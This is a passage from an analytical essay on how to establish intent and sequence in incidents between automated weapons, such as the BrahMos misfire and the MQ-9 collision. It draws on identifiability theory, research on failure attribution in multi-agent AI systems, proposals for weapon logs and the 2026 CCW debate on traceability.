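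On 23 August the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. Pakistan rejected this as inadequate and repeated its request. More details emerged only because one of the officers went to court. In a filing that became public in 2024, the government said the missiles' combat connectors had been left attached to a junction box, and that the launcher's commander had committed an unsafe act that fired one of the missiles. This account differs from the malfunction India first described, and describes an operator's error under the definitions used for the patrol boats.

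The later account is more believable than the first because it embarrasses the Indian air force, but Pakistan cannot check it. Pakistan could use radar to establish where the missile went. The lack of a warhead fits an accident, but it also fits a deliberate test of Pakistan's air defences by someone who wanted to avoid starting a war. To rule out a test, Pakistan would need evidence of what the launch crew intended, which only India has.

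India's defence minister told parliament that the government was reviewing its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such weapons. Pakistan had to decide whether to retaliate while India was still silent, and it chose not to. There is no public explanation of why the missile followed its path or how soon Indian commanders knew where it was heading.

### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea, 2023

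On 14 March 2023 an American MQ-9 surveillance drone crashed into the Black Sea after an encounter with a Russian Su-27 fighter. The US military said that two fighters had harassed it for 30 to 40 minutes, dumping fuel on it and flying in front of it, until one struck its propeller. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact. It said the drone had been flying towards the Russian border with its transponder off, had manoeuvred sharply and had then lost control.

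The drone had been sending video to its operators, so the United States still had a record after losing the aircraft. Russia had its pilots' accounts and whatever its fighters' instruments recorded. On 16 March the Pentagon released 42 seconds of edited footage, in which a fighter approaches the drone from behind, releasing fuel, and passes close by. On a second pass it comes closer and the picture breaks up. When the picture returns, one of the propeller's blades is bent.

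The camera did not capture the impact, but the damaged propeller blade is strong evidence of a collision, and a sharp turn by the drone would not explain the damage. The released footage is much weaker evidence of intent, because it could look the same whether the pilot misjudged the distance or aimed for the propeller. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the interception was deliberate but that it was unclear whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone. Russia later decorated the pilots, which shows it approved of the interception but not that it had ordered a collision.

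The published times also differ. The United States put the collision at 7:03 a.m. Central European Time, while Russia said the drone went down at about 9:30 a.m. Moscow time, about 27 minutes later. Both could be right if the damaged drone stayed in the air that long, or one could be wrong. The drone's complete telemetry would settle this, but the Pentagon has published only the edited video.

The two governments held no joint inquiry. Russia said it would try to recover the wreckage, which American officials said lay under more than a kilometre of water. The United States said it had taken steps to protect sensitive information on the drone. American officials later told reporters that they had moved drone flights further from Crimea. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the Russian manoeuvres would have broken an existing agreement on naval and air incidents if the drone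 had carried a crew.

### Drones over Poland, 2025

A better-documented encounter took place on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace over some seven hours. Polish and allied aircraft shot down up to four of them, with human pilots and commanders deciding when to fire. Because the drones came down on Polish soil, Poland had most of the wreckage as well as its own radar data. Russia said it had not intended to hit targets in Poland and offered talks. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Poland about them, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. The number of drones makes an accident less likely, but Russia's flight plans would be better evidence. Polish officials at first blamed a drone for wrecking the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki, but a minister later acknowledged that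 the evidence pointed to a missile from a Polish fighter.

### The five incidents compared

The wait for the most important evidence ranged from two days, for the drone's video, to more than nine years, for the Korean airliner's recorders.

| Incident | Who held the records | What they released, and when | What changed | Still disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Soviet Union: flight recorders, command tapes, radar plots. United States and Japan: intercepts, air traffic tapes | Intercepts within a week; original recorder tapes in January 1993 | International rules on intercepting airliners, 1984 to 1986 | Whether the airliner was in Soviet airspace when hit; parts of ICAO's conclusions |
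| Iran Air 655, 1988 | United States: Aegis tapes, crew testimony. Iran: best placed to supply recorders and wreckage | US report within seven weeks; ICAO report in November 1988 | Guidance to US crews; proposals for new displays; ICAO manuals, 1990 | Why the airliner did not answer; whether the false height reports decided the outcome |
| Patriot shoot-downs, 2003 | United States: Patriot data. Britain: Tornado wreckage and maintenance records | British findings in May 2004; US summaries in 2004 and 2005 | Proposals for more human oversight and better links between batteries | Source of the false missile track; share of blame between software and crews |
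| BrahMos missile, 2022 | India: launcher, maintenance records, crew. Pakistan: radar track, wreckage | Pakistani track after one day; Indian findings in August 2022, with more in 2024 | Three dismissals; a review of Indian procedures | What caused the flight path; when Indian commanders knew; no joint inquiry |
| MQ-9 collision, 2023 | United States: video and telemetry. Russia: fighters' data, pilots' accounts | 42 seconds of US video after two days | US drone flights reportedly moved further from Crimea | Whether the pilot meant to hit the drone; Russia denies any contact |

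## What one side's records can and cannot show

Pakistan's radar track of the BrahMos missile could not show whether India had launched it by accident. Even if one side's log accurately records everything the other side did, it may not show whether those actions were accidental.

Suppose A and B are automated systems on opposite sides of a border, and a single number measures the strength of each hostile act. A's software responds to each act by B with an act 1.5 times as strong. A's log of a clash contains six entries.

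| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting side | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

A's officers can explain their own side of the log. A's first act was a warning shot, and its next two, 3 and 9, were each 1.5 times what A had just received. The officers can explain B's side in at least two ways. B's software may double whatever it receives, so that 1 produced 2, 3 produced 6 and 9 produced 18. Or B's commander may have ordered an attack in three waves of 2, 6 and 18 the night before, with B's system ignoring A throughout.

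Both explanations fit every entry, but they differ on what would have happened if A had held fire. If B only doubles what it receives, it would have done nothing. If B was carrying out a plan, it would have attacked at full strength anyway. A should therefore change its software if the first explanation is right, and prepare for war if the second is.

The doubling rule explains three acts with one number, but this is only slight evidence for it, because A's own rule creates most of the pattern. If B's commander planned to triple the strength of each wave, A's replies tripled as well, and each of B's later waves was bound to be twice the act before it. The only coincidence is that the first wave was twice A's warning shot, and a commander who knew the usual strength of A's warning shots could have arranged that.

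### Two equations and a hidden input

The example is a special case of two response equations. Let *a*ₜ be the strength of A's act in round *t*, and *b*ₜ the strength of B's act that follows it:

*a*ₜ = α*b*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

*b*ₜ = β*a*ₜ + *v*ₜ

The response strengths, α and β, measure how strongly each side reacts to one unit of hostile action. The inputs *u* and *v* stand for everything else that makes a side act, such as an order, a false alarm or a malfunction. A's officers know that α is 1.5 and that *u* was 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, but they do not know β or *v*.

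Rearranging B's equation gives *v*ₜ = *b*ₜ − β*a*ₜ. For any value of β, this formula gives hidden inputs that reproduce the log exactly. The table shows four examples.

| B's response strength (β) | Hidden inputs on B's side (*v*) | B's acts in the log | B's acts if A never fires | αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 6, 18 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 9 | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 3, 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 | 2, 6, 18 | 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 | 0.75 |
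| 0 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 6, 18 | 0 |

The product αβ in the last column measures one full round of the exchange. If A raises an act by one unit, B raises its reply by β, and A then raises its next act by αβ. When the product is above 1, even a small disturbance grows until someone intervenes or one side runs out of weapons. When it is below 1, the disturbance fades. With β at 0.5, for example, A's warning shot alone would have drawn replies of 0.5, 0.375 and so on, adding up to 2, and B's hidden inputs would account for the rest of the escalation. A's log is therefore consistent with both a pair of systems that escalate by themselves and a pair that would calm down if people left them alone.

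A longer log of the same kind would not help. Each new round adds one equation and one hidden input, so the unknowns still outnumber the equations.

Economists and statisticians call such explanations observationally equivalent: they predict the same observations, so data of that kind cannot favour one over the other. In the formal version given by Dufour and Hsiao (2006), which allows for chance, two structures are equivalent if they give the same probability distribution for almost all possible data, and a quantity is identifiable only if all equivalent structures give it the same value. By this definition, A's data do not identify β. According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistical Identifiability*, equivalent structures would be impossible to tell apart even if data were so abundant that the distributions were fully known.

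The classic example, from Koopmans (1949), *Identification in Economic Model Construction*, is a single product whose price and quantity depend on both supply and demand. Sales records show only the points where the supply and demand lines cross, and any number of different lines can pass through the same point. A military log has the same limitation, since each entry for B may reflect both a reaction to A and B's own intentions.

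If B's hidden inputs only ever add to its attacks, A can still infer that β is at most 2, because a larger value would require negative inputs. A's officers could then keep the product below 1 by replying with less than half of what they receive. That would stop the two programs from escalating by themselves, but it would not stop a planned attack. The limit on β fails if B's commander was holding the system back, because that restraint could be hiding a β of 3.

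### Who fired first

So far A's log has listed the acts in the right order, but the order in real logs is often unreliable. Suppose an investigator has both sides' logs. A recorded its first shot at 0.400 seconds past noon, on a clock accurate to within 150 milliseconds. B recorded its first shot at 0.600 seconds, on a clock accurate to within 100 milliseconds. A's shot could have come anywhere from 0.250 to 0.550 seconds, and B's from 0.500 to 0.700. B could have fired at 0.510 and A at 0.540, so the investigator cannot tell who fired first.

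The recorded gap is 200 milliseconds, which is less than the two clocks' combined error of 250 milliseconds, so the records cannot show that A fired first, as a gap of 300 milliseconds would have.

With only A's log, the investigator has to estimate when B fired from when its shell landed. Suppose the shell landed at 3.500 seconds past noon after travelling three kilometres at an average speed between 900 and 1,100 metres a second. The flight took between 2.73 and 3.33 seconds, so B fired between 0.17 and 0.77 seconds past noon. A fired at 0.400, which is inside that range, so the log cannot show who fired first. An error in the setting of A's clock cancels out because both times come from that clock, but the uncertainty about the shell's speed is larger than the clock errors were. A camera that filmed the flash of B's gun would give a much more precise time. Light covers three kilometres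 in about ten millionths of a second, so the main source of error would be the interval between frames.

Some events can be put in order without clocks. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out how for computers that exchange messages. Lamport's definition of "happened before" has three parts:

- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one in its sequence happened before the later one.
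- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If one event happened before a second, and the second before a third, the first happened before the third.

Hostile acts can be used like messages to work out the order of events. B's radar must have sent out its beam before A's drone detected it. If A's jammer switched on after that detection, the beam also came before the jamming, even if the boats' clocks were an hour apart.

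Lamport calls two events concurrent when no chain of messages links them in either direction, so neither could have affected the other. If each side fired before any sign of the other's shot reached it, the shots were concurrent and neither was a reply. A perfect clock might still show that one shot came 30 milliseconds earlier. The governments would surely argue about that difference, but it would not help explain why either system fired.

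Lamport's method shows only that one event could have affected another, and B may have fired after A's jamming for some unrelated reason. The method also depends on knowing which signals arrived. If B's receiver was switched off when A began to jam, no message reached B, and A's log would not show that.

### What each of B's records would add

If A obtained B's action log and it listed only B's acts, it would confirm the acts of 2, 6 and 18 that A had already recorded, and every row of the table above would still fit. The log would be more useful if it also showed what B's sensors received and who gave orders. If B's receiver had failed when A's act of 3 arrived, B's act of 6 was not a reply to it. An order from the previous evening that listed three waves would come close to proving a planned attack. The absence of such an order would be much weaker evidence against a planned attack, since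 someone could have written the plan into the software.

An analyst who had B's decision logic could read β from it. If the code doubles what it receives, the hidden inputs are all zero and no plan is needed to explain B's replies. The analyst would still need the sensor data, because software responds to what its sensors report rather than to what happened. Suppose the code replies with half of what it receives, but a faulty sensor recorded A's warning shot as 4. B's reply would again be 2, but the sensor would have caused the exaggeration. If the decision logic is a trained model, β may not appear in any line of code, so the analyst would have to run the model on many inputs and measure its responses.

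A joint replay would run both programs together from the recorded starting point, with A's warning shot removed. In the two-system example, simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Real systems have thresholds, several sensors and rules that change with the situation, so their responses to each other are much harder to calculate.

Replays can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a benchmark for AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks in many steps. To keep the test simple, they replaced the agent with a fixed program and let its tools fail at random. They saved snapshots of 24 situations, restored each one several times and compared the results with the original run.

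The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 situations. But they differed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed every difference. All the runs ended with the same final result, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the error.

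Investigators of a military clash would therefore first need to replay it unchanged and confirm that the replay matches both logs. Otherwise, they could learn little from replaying it with A's behaviour changed. If either program involves chance, they would have to repeat the replay many times and compare averages.

### What A can find out without B

A's officers can look for occasions when A behaved differently. Suppose A's jammer broke down on some patrols, for reasons that had nothing to do with B. B's activity averaged 2.1 on patrols when A jammed at strength 1, and 0.1 on patrols when the jammer was broken. Dividing the difference in B's average activity by the difference in jamming strength gives a β of 2. If B had averaged 2 on both kinds of patrol, β would be close to zero.

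This works only if the variation in A's behaviour is unrelated to B's plans. If A's captains jammed less on calm days, B was probably quieter on those days anyway, so B would appear to respond strongly to A even if its system ignored A. Economists face the same problem with supply and demand, and look for events such as bad weather that affect a crop's supply but not the demand for it. A navy could create suitable variation by choosing at random how close its patrols go to the boundary. Choosing at random when to fire would be reckless, so A would learn less about the acts that could start a war than about mild provocations. B may also use different settings in a crisis.

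B's behaviour towards other countries is a second source of evidence. If B's system also doubled what it received from country C, the doubling rule becomes more likely. But B may have separate rules for each neighbour, and C has to be willing to share its data. The comparison is most convincing when C's encounter happened at a quiet time, because a regional crisis could make B more aggressive towards everyone.

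Response delays can be more revealing because planned attacks and automatic replies usually have different timing. Suppose A acts at 0, 5.3 and 9.1 seconds, and B acts at 0.2, 5.5 and 9.3 seconds. B followed A by 0.2 seconds each time even though A's acts were unevenly spaced, which is hard to explain with a timetable. If B had acted at 0.2, 5.2 and 10.2 seconds, a timetable with five-second intervals would fit much better, and B's second act would have come before the act it supposedly answered.

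The method works only if A's own delays vary. Suppose A's software always takes 0.3 seconds to reply to B, and B attacks every half second according to a plan. A acts at 0, 0.5 and 1.0 seconds and B at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. B follows A by 0.2 seconds each time, as it would if it were reacting. The most automated systems are therefore the hardest to diagnose this way, unless their designers build in some random delay. Even a clear reaction time shows only what triggered B's act, because a commander could have prepared the attack and told the software to wait for A's next move as a pretext.

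Engineers can learn β directly from captured equipment if they can recover its software, as they might from a downed drone. They would learn what that version did with the settings it had at the time. The drone would probably not contain the controlling ship's rules, or an order from headquarters to attack, which is part of the hidden input *v*.

None of these methods gives A a complete picture of B's side, but together they can show whether the two systems could escalate by themselves. If past patrols and measured delays put β between 1 and 2, αβ lies between 1.5 and 3. A's officers would then know that such escalation is possible and that they should weaken A's response, even if they could not prove whether B's commander had planned this particular attack.

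### Why market simulations have better data

Analysts who cannot replay the real programs can simulate them. In an agent-based model, many simulated decision-makers each follow their own rules, and analysts observe how they interact. To calibrate the model, analysts adjust its settings until its output resembles real data.

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) models a market of slow and fast traders that reproduces the main statistical patterns of financial prices. Flash crashes occur in the model when the fast traders leave wide gaps between buying and selling prices and all sell at the same time. If the fast traders cancel their orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter.

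In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin and colleagues (2018) matched one simulated fund more closely to a real participant, setting its holdings and selling behaviour so that it placed sell orders much as the large seller did on 6 May 2010. The model produced a crash and a recovery, and waiting buy orders fell almost to zero just before the crash. But volatility returned to normal as soon as the fund had finished selling, whereas the real market stayed volatile for longer. The model's other traders have no strategy, so they cannot keep trading differently after a shock. Matching the fund to good data on the seller did not make these other traders realistic.

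Observational equivalence can return even with detailed market data. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) describes an earlier attempt to calibrate Jacob Leal and colleagues' model. The attempt had some success with the settings that control order prices. The settings for traders' behaviour were degenerate, meaning that different values fitted the data about equally well, although the model reproduced several known features of markets. This is one reason simulations did not end the dispute over 2010.

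Models of military crises have a much weaker basis than models of trading. A trading firm may run the same program thousands of times in a day, and an exchange records every order and how others respond. Many of the hidden inputs, such as a client's need for cash, vary from trade to trade and partly average out. Two rival forces may have one serious clash in ten years and use different software each time. The hidden inputs in a clash also include the other side's intentions, which a modeller cannot treat as random noise because they are what is in dispute.

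A force can calibrate some parts of a crisis model from its own tests and exercises, including the range of its sensors and the speed of its replies, but it still has to guess the opponent's rules. When A's analysts simulate A holding fire, B's total attack is 0 if they enter a β of 2, and 26 if they enter a β of 0 and three planned waves. The difference comes entirely from what they assumed about B. A better use of the simulation is to try many possible opponents and check whether A's rules are safe against most of them.

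### Assigning blame with complete logs

Research on teams of AI agents is one test of how much complete logs help. In these teams, several agents work on one task. One might plan, while another searches the web and a third writes code. When the team fails, developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Nothing is hidden from them and no agent has a reason to mislead them, so finding the mistake should be much easier than diagnosing a clash between rival forces.

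*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the error that made a team of agents fail. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams, and human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The models looked for this error by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain it. With the best method, they named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time. They identified the exact step at most 25.5 percent of the time in logs from automatically designed teams and 8.8 percent in the longer logs from hand-designed teams.

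Newer methods do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Who&When logs to recent models with simple instructions. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace how each suspected error spread. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checked whether each agent had correctly used the information it received, without giving the system the right answer to the task.

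| Study | Failures tested | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When, all | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When Pro, text sample | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Average over five groups from both benchmarks | 66.8 | 57.6 |

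The highest scores come from a benchmark with artificial errors. To build *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the first part of successful runs exactly and then inserted a mistake, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the mistakes that turned success into failure. This makes the labels more reliable, but an inserted mistake may be easier to spot than a natural one. Guo and colleagues also found that the planning agent's own record of its instructions could reveal the inserted step, which was the only step that did not match that record in 636 of 811 runs. They removed those records before testing.

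Some of the remaining errors come from the models rather than the logs. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small language models as they read. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 percent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 percent.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much each kind of record helps diagnosis. The Who&When logs contain agents' outputs but not their inputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When impossible to diagnose reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs, each system's setup and a way to rerun it. Given only outputs, which resemble an action log, their method identified the step responsible for the failure 17 percent of the time. Adding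 inputs and setup, which cover much of the decision logic, raised this to 30 percent, and adding replay raised it only to 33 percent. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 54 to 66 and then 67 percent.

Replay may have added so little partly because the experts' labels were themselves uncertain. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether acting on a diagnosis repairs the run. A model reads a failed run and changes one action, and the original agent then continues from that point five times. Because some runs would succeed on a second try anyway, the study subtracts the success rate of reruns that repeat the agent's original action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair shows that the new action would have prevented the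 failure, though the original mistake may have come earlier.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures in simulated customer service and confirmed in only 66 that a particular step had made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. By convention, the step labelled as decisive in such cases is one near the end of the run. A rule that always picked the last step scored between 67 and 96 percent without using anything in the run's content, but it did little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm. A clash between two forces could also have several points at which either side might have stopped, and no single act that made the outcome inevitable.

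Experts can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three specialists the complete logs of 289 runs. The specialists disagreed about which step had caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept starting with code. Investigators of the clash between the patrol boats could likewise agree on every entry in both logs and still blame different captains if they disagreed about whether A had a right to send its drone across the disputed boundary.

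## What autonomous weapons should record, and which rules require it

A log that lists only a weapon's actions leaves out much of what an investigator needs. In Chen and colleagues' tests on teams of AI agents, diagnosis improved markedly when the logs also included inputs and setup. An autonomous weapon could record its own inputs and setup automatically. The table shows what boat B's defensive system might have stored when it opened fire.

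| Field | Example entry on boat B | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12:00:03.420, clock error at most 20 milliseconds | Whether the shot came before or after an event in another log |
| Sensor inputs | Radar signal and camera images from the last minute | Whether there was really something to detect |
| Classification and confidence | Track 0412: drone 0.81, bird 0.17, other 0.02 | How close the system came to a different answer |
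| Software and model version | Fire control 7.2, classifier 4.1, settings of 3 May | Which decision logic to examine or rerun |
| Operating mode | Automatic, no confirmation needed | Whether a person had to approve the shot |
| Human commands | Captain selected automatic mode at 11:42; none since | Who authorised what, and when |
| Communication status | Link to headquarters lost at 12:00:02.900 | Whether an order to stop could have arrived |
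| Action taken | Twelve rounds fired under the jamming rule | What B did, and which rule led to it |

A confidence score of 0.81 can be taken to mean that the classifier is right 81 percent of the time only if testers have checked its scores against known objects. The log should also include the second-ranked classification, because a system that nearly classified the drone as a bird has a different fault from one that gave every alternative a low score.

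The system should also record each decision not to fire. If B's log covered only shots, investigators could not tell whether jamming made B fire in every encounter or in one out of fifty. B's engineers could also use those entries to measure how strongly their system reacts to jamming, which A's engineers can only estimate from outside.

### Replaying a trained model

A trained model turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with millions of stored numbers, called weights. No line of code defines a drone, so to find out why B's classifier gave track 0412 a score of 0.81, investigators have to rerun it with changes to the image and see how the score changes.

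Investigators can reproduce a classifier's decision only with the same weights and the same input. Suppose B's system treats an object as a drone when its classifier gives a score of at least 0.80. Version 4.1 scores an image of the object at 0.81, so the radar locks on and the clash begins. A week later engineers retrain the classifier, and version 4.2 scores the same image at 0.77. An investigator who had only the new version would wrongly conclude that B's system would have ignored the object. A compressed copy of the image could cause the same mistake, because compression discards fine detail and version 4.1 might score the copy at 0.79.

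Some models also use earlier images or random numbers, so the log has to include those. If a model keeps learning during the mission, the system has to save a copy of its weights after each update. The processor can also matter when a score is close to a threshold, since different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

The model takes little space to store. A classifier with 50 million two-byte weights takes up 100 megabytes, and a navy needs to archive only one copy of each version, however many weapons run it. Sensor data take far more. The rates below are illustrative, and a large warship's radar could produce much more data.

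| Data | Calculation | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed colour video, 1920 × 1080 pixels | 6.2 megabytes × 30 images a second | 672 gigabytes |
| Raw radar signal | 50 million samples a second × 4 bytes | 720 gigabytes |
| Images as the classifier receives them, 640 × 640 pixels | 1.23 megabytes × 30 images a second | 133 gigabytes |
| Compressed video | 8 megabits a second | 3.6 gigabytes |
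| Tracks and decisions | 100 objects × 10 updates a second × 100 bytes | 0.36 gigabytes |

An hour of raw video and radar therefore comes to about 1.4 terabytes. A system could instead keep compressed video and tracks for the whole patrol, and save the raw data only for a minute before and after each engagement. A ten-hour patrol with five engagements would then need about 270 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer solid-state drive weighing around ten grams.

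If even that is too much, the third row is a useful compromise. With the exact images that reached the classifier, investigators can replay it perfectly, but they can't check the earlier steps that cropped and shrank the camera's picture, or find a fault in the camera itself.

### Civilian recorders

Engineers have already designed recorders of this kind for civilian machines. In 2022 the roboticist Alan Winfield and co-authors published a draft open standard for an "ethical black box" in social robots, robots that interact with people. The box is a device or software module that securely records what the robot's sensors detected, what its control software decided and what its motors did, to help investigators study accidents and near misses.

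IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers transparency more generally, setting levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A system can therefore be much more transparent to investigators than to bystanders. This would suit a weapon's owner, who wants its own inquiry to see everything but the public to see almost nothing.

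The same institute's IEEE 1616.1 covers data storage in vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey. After a crash, investigators first need to know whether the driver or the software was in control. United Nations Regulation 157, a binding rule for automated lane-keeping, requires cars to record when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, which is enough to show who was driving but would leave the order of events in the patrol boats' four-second exchange largely unclear.

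The list of what to record carries over to weapons quite well, since a change of operating mode matters as much on a patrol boat as in a car. But with weapons, one can't assume that someone friendly will recover the recorder. Crash investigators usually find the car, and airliners carry their recorders in armoured housings, whereas a weapon may lose its radio link, fall into enemy hands or blow itself up.

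Jamming is the easiest of these to handle. The weapon can write to its own memory and note when it lost its link and its GPS signal, so that investigators can estimate how far its clock had drifted. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, but its launcher can keep a record of the route, the model version and the kinds of target it was to look for, and the drone can send short reports on the way. The record of the final second, when the drone selects what to hit, is the most likely to be missing.

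Defences on ships and bases are much better suited to a recorder, because it stays with the crew unless the ship sinks. They are also among the systems most likely to get into a fast exchange with another machine. A recorder is therefore most practical roughly where a clash like the one between the patrol boats would happen.

### Objections from armed forces

Weight is a serious objection only to recorders with protective housings. Most drones can carry ten grams of memory, but a housing that could survive a crash and a fire might weigh several kilograms, more than a small drone can lift. Cheap weapons should therefore carry recorders without the housing, even though some logs will be lost in fires.

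Bandwidth is a bigger problem. Sending one minute of raw video and radar over a five-megabit radio link would take more than ten hours. Tracks and decisions need less than one megabit a second, so they would fit, but any transmission can give away the weapon's position. A ship can store its data until it returns to port, but a one-way drone has to send some of its data or lose nearly all of it.

Commanders also worry about what an enemy could learn from a captured log. If A's officers read B's log, they would find the two-kilometre rule and the 0.80 threshold, and could use them to provoke or avoid a response. Encryption largely prevents this, because a weapon can carry a key that only locks data while the key that unlocks it stays ashore. The weapon also has to carry its model in a form it can run, so a captor able to get into the electronics would probably learn more from the model than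 from the locked log. Despite this encryption, a spy with access to the keys ashore could copy years of logs at once from the archive there.

Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer, because it concerns a log's purpose rather than its side effects. A log might prove that a commander ignored a warning, and a prosecutor might obtain it. One reply is that the log might equally clear the commander, and that a force with no records has only its word against a false accusation. Another is that forces learn from embarrassing data, as when the tapes from USS Vincennes led Admiral Crowe to recommend better displays.

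These replies will persuade a government that expects its logs to usually clear it of blame. They are weakest for a government that expects its logs to usually implicate it, which is a reason to make logs compulsory.

### What existing rules require

Several rules bear on the question, but they differ in legal force and none contains a list like the one for boat B.

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires |
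|---|---|---|
| Duty to investigate suspected war crimes | Binding on states under customary law | An investigation of crimes that a state's own forces may have committed; no particular records |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it | Human judgment over the use of force, and AI consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles, including "traceable" |
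| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | A political commitment by allies | "Explainability and traceability" in AI applications |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Not binding; more than 50 states have endorsed it | Methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law | Automatic logs for high-risk AI, but not for systems used exclusively for military purposes |

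The duty to investigate is the strongest of the rules that apply to armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists it in its study of customary humanitarian law, and the Geneva Conventions also require states to search for people accused of grave breaches. Investigations need evidence, so the duty gives armed forces a good reason to keep logs.

But most interaction failures would not trigger this duty, which is designed for events such as the strike on the school in Minab. If B's system misreads a signal and fires on a warship, the shot may start a war and may breach the ban on using force against another state. It is not necessarily a war crime, because warships are lawful targets in an armed conflict.

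In the Pentagon's principles, "traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents. The Political Declaration uses very similar language. Both mainly concern how engineers build a system, so a manufacturer could document all its training data, satisfy the principle and still deliver a gun that stores nothing about its shots.

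The EU's law shows that legislators can require logging, but it applies that duty to civilian systems and excludes armed forces.

### The traceability clause in Geneva

A record-keeping rule came closest to international agreement in 2026, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had worked since 2024 on the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Under its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states "must ensure" that they have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate humanitarian law. The draft did not require states to keep a log.

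The July 2026 draft went further, with a paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains unofficial transcripts of the early September debate, generated by speech-recognition software.

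Delegates did not agree on what "traceable" meant. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September, the British delegate said the term generally refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Britain suggested referring simply to explainability. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed a more practical definition that, unlike Britain's, clearly calls for a log, "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors" of the weapons.

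The most useful proposal came from Utrecht University's delegate, who argued that traceability belonged in the paragraph on investigations because it matters most when somebody has to investigate. The delegate proposed adding a sentence there to ask states to keep operational logs or similar records, detailed enough to reconstruct and check how the weapons had functioned. This would still have been a recommendation, and it did not specify which fields to record or for how long. Universities can speak at these meetings but do not take part in the decision.

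Pakistan's delegate made the main argument for traceability, saying that a state cannot investigate effectively or hold anyone to account after a weapon has operated unless designers have built traceability into it. When Turkey's delegate said it was still unsettled how to decide which individual is responsible when no human chose the target, the chair made much the same point as Pakistan.

The opponents raised legal objections, not practical ones about weight or bandwidth. Russia said the terms were unclear and offered to work on definitions. Israel also found the standard unclear and could not see how it related to humanitarian law. The United States wanted a closer link to that law and preferred to delete the subparagraph, though it was willing to work on the concepts.

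The complaint about vagueness is fair for the word "traceable", which even its supporters defined in different ways. It applies much less to Utrecht's sentence, which named a specific kind of record. That sentence is also more clearly linked to humanitarian law, because it would have supported investigations of possible violations.

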